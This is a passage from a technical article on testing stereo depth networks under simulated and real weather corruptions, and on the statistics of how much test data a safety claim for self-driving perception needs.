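When visibility is 45 m, 51% of the light from an object 10 m away reaches the camera, but only 5% from an object 45 m away. The rest of what the camera records is grey haze.

### Rain in two cameras

For a stereo network, the corruption must also look right from both cameras. With KITTI's cameras (fB = 388.8), a raindrop 2 m away has a disparity of 194 pixels. Simulated rain is unrealistic if the program pastes the same rain layer into both images, because every drop then has a disparity of zero, as if it were infinitely far away. It is also unrealistic if the program draws separate rain for each image, because the drops then have no correct match.

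Other effects should differ between the cameras, because each sensor has its own random noise and frost forms a different pattern on each lens. Simulated fog has to thicken with distance. Tests of networks that use several frames also need rain that falls smoothly from one frame to the next.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) built these rules into a benchmark. It contains 20 corrupted versions of each of the 2,000 test frames in Spring, a set of rendered stereo videos. The corruptions cover colour, blur, noise, image quality (such as heavy JPEG compression) and weather. Snow and rain are particles that move through the 3D scene, and fog follows the formula above with a visibility of 45 m.

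Because Spring's true test disparities are secret, Oei and colleagues used another network to estimate the depths they needed to simulate fog, rain and snow. On Spring's validation images, that network's estimates were off by 1.09 pixels on average, so the simulated weather contains some depth errors.

They used only one strength per corruption because a single network's output for all 20 corruptions can fill 2.1 terabytes. To make the strengths comparable, they adjusted each corruption until the image reached a target SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The target was about 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, which lowers SSIM more than blur does. In a small user study, people chose the intended strength as the most reasonable of three in 87% of comparisons.

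### What hurts stereo networks most

Oei and colleagues tested nine networks for optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames), two for scene flow (motion in 3D) and four stereo designs. They ran two of the stereo designs with both SceneFlow and KITTI weights. The table shows how many pixels, on average, each corruption shifted the disparity estimates of the SceneFlow-trained networks. The last row instead gives the error against ground truth on clean images.

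| | RAFT-Stereo | ACVNet | LEAStereo | GANet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Defocus blur | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Impulse noise | 21.2 | 53.1 | 85.2 | 38.9 |
| Rain | 79.4 | 12.9 | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| Snow | 51.3 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 17.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 12.1 |
| Median of all 20 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Error on clean images | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

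Noise, rain and snow degrade a model's estimates far more than changes in brightness or focus do. Impulse noise that turned 7.5% of the pixels black or white shifted LEAStereo's disparity estimates by 85 pixels on average.

The networks have different weaknesses. RAFT-Stereo is the least affected by impulse noise and by far the most affected by rain. ACVNet comes second by the average and last by the median, so the overall ranking depends on which summary is used. Someone choosing a network for a rainy city should look at the rain row.

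Most of the errors that rain causes are probably outside the drops. Oei and colleagues excluded all rain pixels, about 90% of the image, from the optical flow score, and the score changed by at most 5%. The networks had spread the drops' motion into the surrounding background.

### What a stability score leaves out

RobustSpring scores a network by comparing its output on the corrupted image with its output on the clean one, without using ground truth. If f is the network, I the clean image and Iᶜ the corrupted one, the score is either the average of |f(I) − f(Iᶜ)| over the pixels or the share of pixels where this difference exceeds a threshold.

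A network that reported 50 pixels everywhere, whatever the image, would get a perfect score, as would one that missed a lamp post equally in sunshine and in rain. Oei and colleagues point out the problem of constant output. They deliberately kept accuracy out of the score because a single number would mix two different qualities, and they publish the score next to Spring's accuracy results. GANet has the smallest average change in the table but the largest error on clean images, so both sets of results are needed.

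The average error on corrupted images is at most the clean error plus the change in the estimates, and at least the difference between the two, if both averages cover the same pixels. For GANet in rain, it must therefore be between about 21.9 and 31.1 pixels (26.5 ± 4.6). The range is less helpful when the change is small. Fog moves RAFT-Stereo's estimates by 1.6 pixels and its clean error is 3.0, so its error in fog could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.6 pixels, or roughly half to one and a half times the clean error.

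### Older and newer networks in DispBench

Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *DISPBENCH*, instead measured errors against ground truth, using 15 of the Common Corruptions at all five strengths. They tested two older convolutional networks, GwcNet and CFNet, and two versions of a newer transformer, STTR and STTR-light. Both transformer versions match the pixels of the two images by attention instead of building a cost volume. The test images came from FlyingThings3D, the largest part of SceneFlow.

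On clean images, all four networks had average errors in single digits, and the two transformers, STTR and its light version, did better than the two older networks. Under noise, errors rose to as much as about 100 pixels. All four performed fairly well under changes in brightness and contrast and under JPEG compression. In simulated snow, frost and fog, every network got worse, but the transformers got much worse than the older networks. In frost and fog, the full-size STTR did worse than the light version.

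This result is a good reason not to choose a network by its clean score alone. It is weak evidence about transformers in general, since STTR and STTR-light are variants of one design. The simulated weather may also have contributed to the result. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues applied the same corruption at the same strength to both images, but these are 2D effects that don't depend on distance. A network could fail on them because the two views contradict each other in a way that real fog would not cause.

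### Does simulated corruption predict real behaviour?

Oei and colleagues report that it does, at least well enough to help choose a model. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues conclude that corrupting a synthetic dataset does not represent real corruption, and that this rules out driving simulators such as CARLA for the purpose. Their experiments have little in common:

| | Oei and colleagues | Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues |
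| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Optical flow | Stereo |
| Networks compared | Those in the optical-flow benchmark (nine) | GwcNet and STTR |
| Corruption | Noise | 15 types, including noise and weather |
| Simulated side | Corrupted Spring images | Corrupted FlyingThings3D images |
| Real side | The 20 noisiest KITTI images | KITTI images with simulated corruption |
| Result | Similar ranking, with one outlier | No correlation |

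KITTI has no clean versions of its noisy images, so Oei and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on the noisiest tenth of the images with its accuracy on the rest. Networks that were stable under simulated noise also lost little accuracy on the noisy images. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because it had trained on it.

This noise is real but very mild. Its estimated levels run from 2.4 to 3.5, apparently on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, while RobustSpring's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 29 on that scale. Half of the 20 images are numbered consecutively, from 60 to 69, so they may show only a few places. The check supports using simulated noise to rank optical-flow networks, but it did not include stereo networks, rain or fog.

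The evidence in *DISPBENCH* is weaker. Only two of the four designs had public KITTI weights, and two networks can be ranked in only two ways. The two sides of the comparison also differed in both weights and images, because one used networks trained on FlyingThings3D and the other used networks fine-tuned on KITTI. Fine-tuning can change a stereo network's behaviour drastically, as it did with IGEV-Stereo, so the rendered images may not have caused the mismatch.

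The experiment includes no real bad weather. The link to real conditions comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which studied a different task, labelling each pixel as road, car, person and so on. It compared scores on artificially corrupted street images with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and found a correlation of 0.759 across networks. *DISPBENCH* argues that if corrupted real images represent real weather, and corrupted synthetic images do not behave like corrupted real ones, then corrupted synthetic images do not represent real weather.

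This argument does not establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. If A has no correlation with B, and B has a correlation of 0.759 with C, the correlation between A and C can still be anything from −0.65 to 0.65.

The overall figure of 0.759 also conceals large differences between conditions:

| Simulated effect | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
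| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted the networks' ranking in real fog better than simulated fog did, so an effect's name is a poor guide to what it represents. A developer can use a high correlation only to predict which network is likely to do better, because the correlation would be the same even if every network did twice as badly in real snow as in simulated snow.

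### Real fog and rain

DrivingStereo has included stereo images of real bad weather with true disparities since 2019, although *DISPBENCH* states that no such dataset exists. The DrivingStereo weather set contains 500 image pairs each for sunny, cloudy, foggy and rainy conditions, and *Lite Any Stereo V2* held out all 2,000 pairs for testing.

A 2023 experiment on these images showed how misleading rendered weather could be. Chen, Wang and Mordohai (2023), in *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching*, trained GwcNet on some of the rendered streets of Virtual KITTI 2. They tested it on another rendered street in four conditions and on DrivingStereo's four subsets, with these shares of wrong pixels:

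| Rendered | Error | Real | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 1.7% | Cloudy | 5.2% |
| Sunset | 1.8% | Sunny | 7.0% |
| Fog | 1.8% | Fog | 8.9% |
| Rain | 1.7% | Rain | 17.4% |

Rendered rain did not affect the network's error, but its error in real rain was more than three times its error under real clouds. Chen and colleagues explain that the renderer darkened and blurred the scene but left out the glow of light scattered by fog and the reflections in standing water. Virtual KITTI 2 shows its streets in ten conditions, so the network had probably also seen rendered fog and rain in training. This result supports *DISPBENCH*'s conclusion better than the experiment in *DISPBENCH* does, although it comes from one older renderer.

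Newer networks do much better in real weather. In *RobuSTereo*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 earlier networks on the same four subsets. In rain, the error was 48.9% for a GwcNet trained on SceneFlow, 11.0% for IGEV-Stereo, about 5% for three recent networks trained on mixtures of synthetic and real data, and 1.9% for their own network.

The weather images used for training came from an image generator. A language model lists keywords for the weather, such as "wet pavement", and the generator redraws a clear photograph to match, guided by a depth map that keeps the shapes in place. The two views of a stereo pair would otherwise differ at random, so an extra step merges similar patches from the left and right images during generation. A network called StereoBase, trained on the generated images, got 2.1% of pixels wrong across the four subsets with this step and 6.0% without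 it.

Wang and colleagues also trained StereoBase on other datasets, which helps to show where the improvement came from:

| Training data | Rain | Fog | Sunny | Cloudy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SceneFlow | 8.6% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| KITTI | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated weather | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Training on KITTI's ordinary street photographs accounts for most of the gain over SceneFlow, even in fog and rain. Adding generated weather to such photographs reduced the error further in rain but hardly at all in fog. IGEV-Stereo's error in fog was slightly higher after training on generated weather (2.2%) than after training on KITTI (2.0%). In this test, photographs of real streets in clear weather were better training data than rendered images of streets that included bad weather.

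One network's good results in real rain did not carry over to a second dataset. Its error was 1.9% in DrivingStereo's rain, but on SeeingThroughFog, a harder set of real driving images, it got 15.7% of pixels wrong in rain, 20.1% in dense fog and 23.4% in snow. It was still the best of the networks tested on SeeingThroughFog. The two datasets differ in cameras, roads, rain intensity and label quality, so nobody can say how much of the eightfold increase in error comes from the rain itself.

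Even within DrivingStereo, the subsets differ in more than weather. *Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of monocular networks on the cloudy, foggy and rainy images. All nine networks with results on these subsets had larger relative errors on the cloudy images than on the foggy ones. Depth Anything V2, for example, was off by 15.1% on the cloudy images and 10.3% on the foggy ones, after alignment of scale and offset. Fog does not make distance easier to judge, so the foggy images must show easier scenes or have labels on easier points. Unlike comparing a clean image with a corrupted copy, comparing these subsets therefore does not isolate the effect of weather.

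One of these networks, RobustDepth, was trained on rendered rain and fog. Its error in real rain was 16.7%, compared with 13.3% for Depth Anything V2, a general network. The two also differ in many other ways, including the amount of training data, but training on rendered weather did not make up for those differences.

### Distance labels when the laser also fails

Tests in real bad weather have another weakness, because the weather also degrades the laser scanner that measures the true depth. In dense fog or snow, laser light scatters back from the droplets or flakes, and the scanner records a surface where there is none. Wet roads reflect the beam away from the scanner, which then often records no measurement.

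False labels in mid-air make a network look less accurate than it is, because correct estimates are counted as wrong. Missing labels usually make it look more accurate, because the pixels left out of the score tend to be ones where the network is also likely to fail. DrivingStereo's labels are sparse everywhere, and Chen and colleagues noticed that they are sparsest in reflective areas.

As an invented example, suppose a network gets 40% of pixels wrong on mirror-like wet road, which covers a tenth of the image, and 5% wrong elsewhere. Its true error is 8.5%. If the laser returns no label for four-fifths of the wet-road pixels, the measured error falls to 5.8%. Testing on more images of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

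For *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios*, Gruber, Bijelic and colleagues (2019) built four street scenes in a weather chamber, with mannequins as pedestrians. Before adding bad weather, they scanned the scenes in clear air with a surveying instrument accurate to a few millimetres. They then filled the chamber with fog and took pictures as it cleared, from 20 m to 100 m of visibility in steps of 5 m. They also recorded light and heavy rain, by day and by night, for 1,600 samples in all.

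In Gruber and colleagues' chamber tests, stereo methods were much more stable in fog than a monocular network or a method that fills in laser measurements. Visibility was recorded in metres, so the results can be compared directly with a visibility limit in an operational design domain. But each scan took about fiveminutes, so nothing in the scene could move, and 1,600 samples of four scenes provide little evidence of how errors vary from street to street.

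Researchers can also use a chamber to check a simulator. For *SynFog* (2024), they filled a glass box 1.5 m long with mist, measured the mist's density with a laser, and rebuilt the box in Blender with the same lights, objects and camera, so that they could compare real and simulated images at equal fog density. This tests the physics of the simulated fog directly, but the box is too small to test how fog affects distant lights, such as headlights 50 m away.

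### Conditions that are not on the list

A developer who has tested a model on 20 corruptions will still encounter others. Oei and colleagues left out effects such as glare, dust and coloured or moving lights, some of which would require rendering the scene again.

Testing a network under many conditions arguably gives some evidence of how it will handle others. Many conditions harm an image in similar ways, by lowering contrast, hiding detail or adding false detail, and a network that withstands several versions of each has a better chance of withstanding a new one. The correlation of 0.759 between average scores on simulated corruptions and scores in real conditions supports this. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation when they used each network's worst score instead of its average, so the worst score deserves at least as much attention as the average.

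However, that evidence concerns which network will do better. It gives no limit on the error in the new condition, and stereo results show how badly one condition can predict another. RAFT-Stereo's estimates move by 1.6 pixels in simulated fog and by 79.4 in simulated rain. In real weather, Wang and colleagues measured these errors for two networks trained on SceneFlow:

| Network | Sunny | Rain | Fog |
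| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMRF | 3.7% | 12.1% | 4.3% |
| Selective-IGEV | 4.3% | 5.4% | 13.7% |

Anyone who had tested only in rain would have chosen Selective-IGEV, and would have had three times NMRF's error in fog. (Selective-IGEV is the only recent network in the comparison that does much worse in fog than in rain, so this result should be repeated before anyone relies on it.)

Researchers pick corruptions because they are familiar and easy to program, not at random, so the share that a network passes is not the probability that it will pass the next one. Adding more corruptions therefore does not help in the way that adding randomly drawn test images does. Without an assumption that relates a new condition to the tested ones, the results set no limit on the network's error under that condition.

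Conditions also occur together, as on a rainy night, which has darkness, glare, reflections and sensor noise all at once. RobustSpring applies its 20 corruptions one at a time, so it tests none of the 190 possible pairs. Depth Anything V2 had a relative error of 23.0% on 120 real images of rainy nights, compared with 13.3% on DrivingStereo's rainy images. The two sets come from different cameras and cities, so the darkness may explain only part of the difference.

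## How much test data a safety claim needs

Suppose the test scenes are independent random draws from the conditions in which the network will operate, nobody used them to train or choose the network, and the labels reveal every failure. The number of scenes then limits how low a failure rate the test can establish.

### No failures in n trials

Let p be the network's true failure rate. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

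(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A network with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that 95% confidence differs from a 95% probability that the network meets the limit, which would also depend on what was known before the test.

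If a stereo network stayed within its error limit on all 200 public KITTI 2015 pairs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At ten images a second, that rate would mean one failed image about every seven seconds. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure for safety software that acts on demand, and 46,000 trials for 99% confidence.

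Tests of that size are possible. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions one for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. When experts judged the software, the available tests did not statistically represent real demands, and the experts accepted a claim of only one failure in 1,000.

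Ladkin and Littlewood require the test inputs and the later inputs to have identical distributions, because a single new kind of input can cause regular failures. They also require every failure to be detected. If the labels reveal only half of the failures, for instance because the laser scanner gets no return from glass doors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### When the test finds failures

If the network fails k times in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. For a target of one in 10,000, the requirement grows like this:

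| Failures seen | Bound at 95% confidence | Trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

A small test is also hard for a good network to pass. A network that fails once in 20,000 images, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 images without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a network would have to fail only about once in 285,000 images. If the test instead used 170,000 images and allowed up to ten failures, the network that fails once in 20,000 would pass about 76% of the time.

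When developers fix a failure and resume testing, Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the trials since the repair, because a bad repair can do unlimited harm. The case is even stronger for a depth network, since retraining can change every weight. The images that exposed the failure are now development data, so the new test needs fresh images.

### A bound for each condition

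An operational design domain usually lists several conditions, and a bound on the overall failure rate only weakly limits the failure rate in the rare ones. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, a random sample of 30,000 images contains about 300 foggy ones. With no failures among them, the bound on the failure rate in fog is 3/300, or 1%, a hundred times the overall target.

Suppose the domain has 12 combinations of weather, light and road type, and each must meet the target of one in 10,000. Testing each one separately takes 12 × 30,000, or 360,000 images, and each of the 12 conclusions has its own 5% risk of error. To keep the risk that any of them is wrong below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% by 12, which raises the requirement to about 55,000 images per combination and 658,000 in total.

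### Frames from the same clip

Recording hundreds of thousands of video frames is easy, but frames from one clip tend to fail together. If n frames come from clips of m frames each, and r is the correlation between the failures of two frames in the same clip, the effective number of independent frames is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective number of independent frames is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between frames in the same clip. It ranges from the number of frames when r = 0 to the number of clips when r = 1. For 30,000 frames in 100 clips, m is 300. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 150.5, so the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, no more than the 200 pairs in KITTI.

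| Clips | Frames per clip | r | Independent frames | Bound with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.1 | 970 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 15,000 | 0.02% |

Making the clips ten times longer gains nothing here, while spreading the same 30,000 frames over 10,000 places makes them equivalent to 75 times as many independent images. Published depth tests are often closer to the first row. For example, HAMMER's 775 images come from seven scenes, and with r = 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 14 independent images.

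The formula describes how correlation affects the precision of an average, so applying it to a zero-failure result is an approximation. The formula also needs a value for r, which nobody can measure from a test without failures. A developer could estimate r from milder errors, or cautiously count each clip as one trial, though clips from the same street or foggy morning may still be correlated.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for dependence between successive tests and finds that consecutive failures require more testing afterwards than the same number of scattered failures.

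### Failure rates too low to test

Life-critical systems have failure targets far below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets them. They put the usual requirement at a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours corresponds to one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. If the software processes ten inputs a second and any wrong output counts as a system failure, the permitted failure rate is

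10⁻⁹/(10 × 3,600 × 10) = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input

By the zero-failure bound, a depth network would need about 10¹⁵ independent test images to show that it meets this requirement. Nobody could record and label that many different scenes. Processing them is a lesser obstacle, because computers can process recorded images much faster than a car collects them.

Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the progress made during debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

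Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by a Bayesian argument, which Littlewood summarises. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failure and, before the test, every failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. For its chance of failure in the next ten hours to be 10⁻⁹, it would already have to have run for about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

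A large share of the faults left in a program can be rare ones. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test can easily miss all of these faults, although together they may cause failures quite often across many installations.

Both arguments concern the limits of what testing can show before a system goes into service. They do not show that extremely reliable software cannot exist, and Littlewood points to recent civil aircraft whose service records confirmed the claims made for them.

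### RAND's mileage calculation

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

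The requirement is much larger if deaths occur and the aim is to measure the rate:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no higher than humans', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a human-level rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a true 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

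Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before cars went on sale. Driving enough miles to assess injury and crash rates is feasible, and the robotaxi company Waymo has since done so. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

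At that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that distance is enough to answer the question about deaths only if it includes none. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its results, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also come from cities with hardly any snow.

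Waymo's data are strong evidence that road experience can support a claim about injuries within a defined domain. But they measure the whole vehicle, so they do not give the failure rate of any depth network inside it.

### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound does not account for prior knowledge of the system. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but with few or no failures the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only two judgements about the failure rate: the confidence θ that it already meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit for any vehicle, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. They then use whichever prior distribution consistent with both judgements gives the lowest confidence after the test.

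With no failures, their formula for 95% confidence in a limit p reduces to

n ≈ [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε)

Take the human death rate as p and a hundredth of it as ε:

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Death-free miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The result depends heavily on θ. In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test. With θ at 90% and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the classical calculation with one death. The increase is so large because the worst-case prior allows the vehicle to be either almost perfect or slightly worse than the limit, and a death is very strong evidence that it is not almost perfect.

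*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level, but that confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of similar systems. Nobody can yet prove a learned depth network correct in this way, so high prior confidence would have to come mostly from the parts around it.

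### Redundant sensors

A vehicle with a second sensor may be safe even when the depth network fails. If the camera and the other sensor each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Two tests of about 3,000 encounters each could support the individual rates, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million encounters.

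The saving requires the sensors to fail independently. In an invented example, 1% of obstacles are encountered in dense fog, where each sensor misses 10% of them, and neither sensor misses any elsewhere. Each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, both sensors miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all obstacles, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in 1,000,000 given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

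Butler and Finelli make the same point about redundant software. A system might run three programs that each fail on one input in a million, and fail only when at least two are wrong on the same input. At one input a second, its failure rate would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the programs failed independently, but could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour if they didn't. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted, and depth networks with different architectures behave similarly.

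Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer weaknesses than two programs written to the same specification, but they can still share a hidden dependence. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

Littlewood proposes a design that needs a weaker assumption, in which a complex main system has a backup simple enough that engineers can hope to prove it correct. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. This assumes only that whether the backup contains a fault is unrelated to whether the main system fails. The calculation suits simple logic better than sensors,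 though, because fog can make a sensor fail even if its software has no faults.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation can supply many examples of a situation that rarely occurs in road tests. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at night, and the network fails in 20 of 1,000 simulations of this situation. The situation then adds about 0.0001 × 0.02 to the overall failure rate, or two failures per million encounters. A road test would need 1.5 million encounters without a failure to establish an upper bound that low.

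More generally, a developer can draw scenes from a distribution q in which dangerous situations are common, then weight each failure by P(x)/q(x) to correct for the oversampling. Here P(x) is the probability of scene x in real use. The method assumes that the developer knows how common each situation is in real use and that q includes every situation in which the network might fail.

The simulated failure rate must also match the real one. A gap like the one Chen and colleagues found between rendered and real rain could make a safety calculation based on rendered images wrong by a factor of ten. Testing on a million more rendered images would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Physical tests of staged encounters avoid the rendering error, but the calculation still requires the frequencies of those encounters in the real world.

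### From failed frames to hazards per hour

Butler and Finelli's figure of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input treats every wrong output as a system failure. A car can usually survive a bad depth map, so the target for the network can be much less strict than the target for the vehicle. Here is one conversion with invented figures, for a network that fails on one frame in 10,000:

1. At ten frames a second, the network processes 36,000 frames an hour and fails on 3.6 of them.
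2. If failures come in runs of 18 frames on average, there are 0.2 runs an hour.
3. If one run in 1,000 coincides with an obstacle for which the car must brake, there are 0.0002 dangerous runs an hour.
4. If a second sensor misses the obstacle in 1% of those cases, the car fails to brake 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or once in 500,000 hours.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 frames, which 30,000 independent images can support, has become a hazard rate of two per million hours. That may still be too high. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human driving at 25 miles per hour causes about 0.27 deaths per million hours. The car would exceed that rate from this cause alone if more than about one in seven of these braking failures killed someone.

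Each step also needs its own evidence. The third step assumes that depth failures are unrelated to obstacles, but an unfamiliar obstacle can cause a failure, as with the fridge and the dog that MonoDepth rendered as flat road. If obstacles in the car's path caused half the runs, there would be 0.1 dangerous runs an hour instead of 0.0002, and the final rate would be about one braking failure in 1,000 hours.

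A test that counts braking encounters instead of frames avoids the first three steps. Showing that the network misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. If a car has one such encounter every ten hours, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would collect them in about four months, though someone would still have to determine the true distance to each obstacle.

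## What a test can show about conditions it did not sample

If the fleet of 100 cars collects its 30,000 braking encounters between May and August, the data from most cities will include no snow. A bound calculated from those encounters holds only for the conditions in which the cars drove, and customers will also use the vehicle in other conditions.

Let r be the failure rate in the tested conditions, u the failure rate in the untested ones, and q the share of use that takes place in untested conditions. The overall failure rate is

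R = (1 − q)r + qu

The test measures r but gives no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With r at one in 10,000, the possible range of R is:

| Share of use in untested conditions (q) | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 0.009% | 10.01% |

When q is 1%, the highest possible rate is about a hundred times the lowest, and a larger test in the same conditions would not narrow the range.

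The formula also shows that a little extra evidence may be enough. If q is 1% and the target is one failure in 5,000 overall, the failure rate in the untested conditions can be as high as 1%. About 300 independent labelled scenes without a failure would show that it is no higher. But those scenes have to be a random sample of the untested conditions, so someone must first know what the conditions are and where to find them.

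A developer can estimate q without measuring any distances by recording ordinary drives and counting the scenes that fall outside the tested conditions. If none of 30,000 independent scenes fell outside them, the zero-failure bound would put q below one in 10,000. This method works for conditions that people recognise, such as snow and tunnels, but not for changes that people overlook and that affect the network's output, such as a new image-compression setting in the camera.

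### Two worlds with the same test result

The general argument against extending a test result to unsampled conditions has four premises:

1. The test samples scenes only from a set of conditions A.
2. In use, the network also meets conditions B.
3. Two worlds are possible that have the same scenes and distances in A. In the first, the network stays within its error limit throughout B. In the second, it exceeds the limit on every scene in B.
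4. The test result depends only on scenes from A, so each possible result is equally likely in both worlds.

Any rule for turning test results into a verdict therefore approves the network equally often in both worlds. A rule that approves it 95% of the time in the first world also approves it 95% of the time in the second, where the network always fails in B. Premise 4 is true for a test of any size, so the two approval rates stay equal however many scenes from A are added.

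The third premise is the most open to dispute. A test run only from Monday to Friday has not sampled Saturdays, but nobody expects a depth network to fail on Saturdays, because the day of the week does not affect how light reaches a camera. The argument shows that a claim about B always rests on an assumption linking B to A, which the test itself cannot supply, but it does not show that the second world is likely. For stereo networks, the assumption that good results carry over to a new place has failed often enough to need its own evidence. The version of IGEV-Stereo fine-tuned on Booster, for example, got 93% of ETH3D's pixels wrong.

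### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theorists have worked out what such an assumption has to contain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model h that gives yes-or-no answers. Its developers train it in a source domain S and use it in a target domain T. They proved that

error in T ≤ error in S + ½d(S, T) + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to measure it |
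| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in S | How often h is wrong in the source domain | Labelled source data |
| d(S, T), the divergence | Take any two models of the same class as h and compare how often they disagree in S and in T. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. | Unlabelled inputs from both domains |
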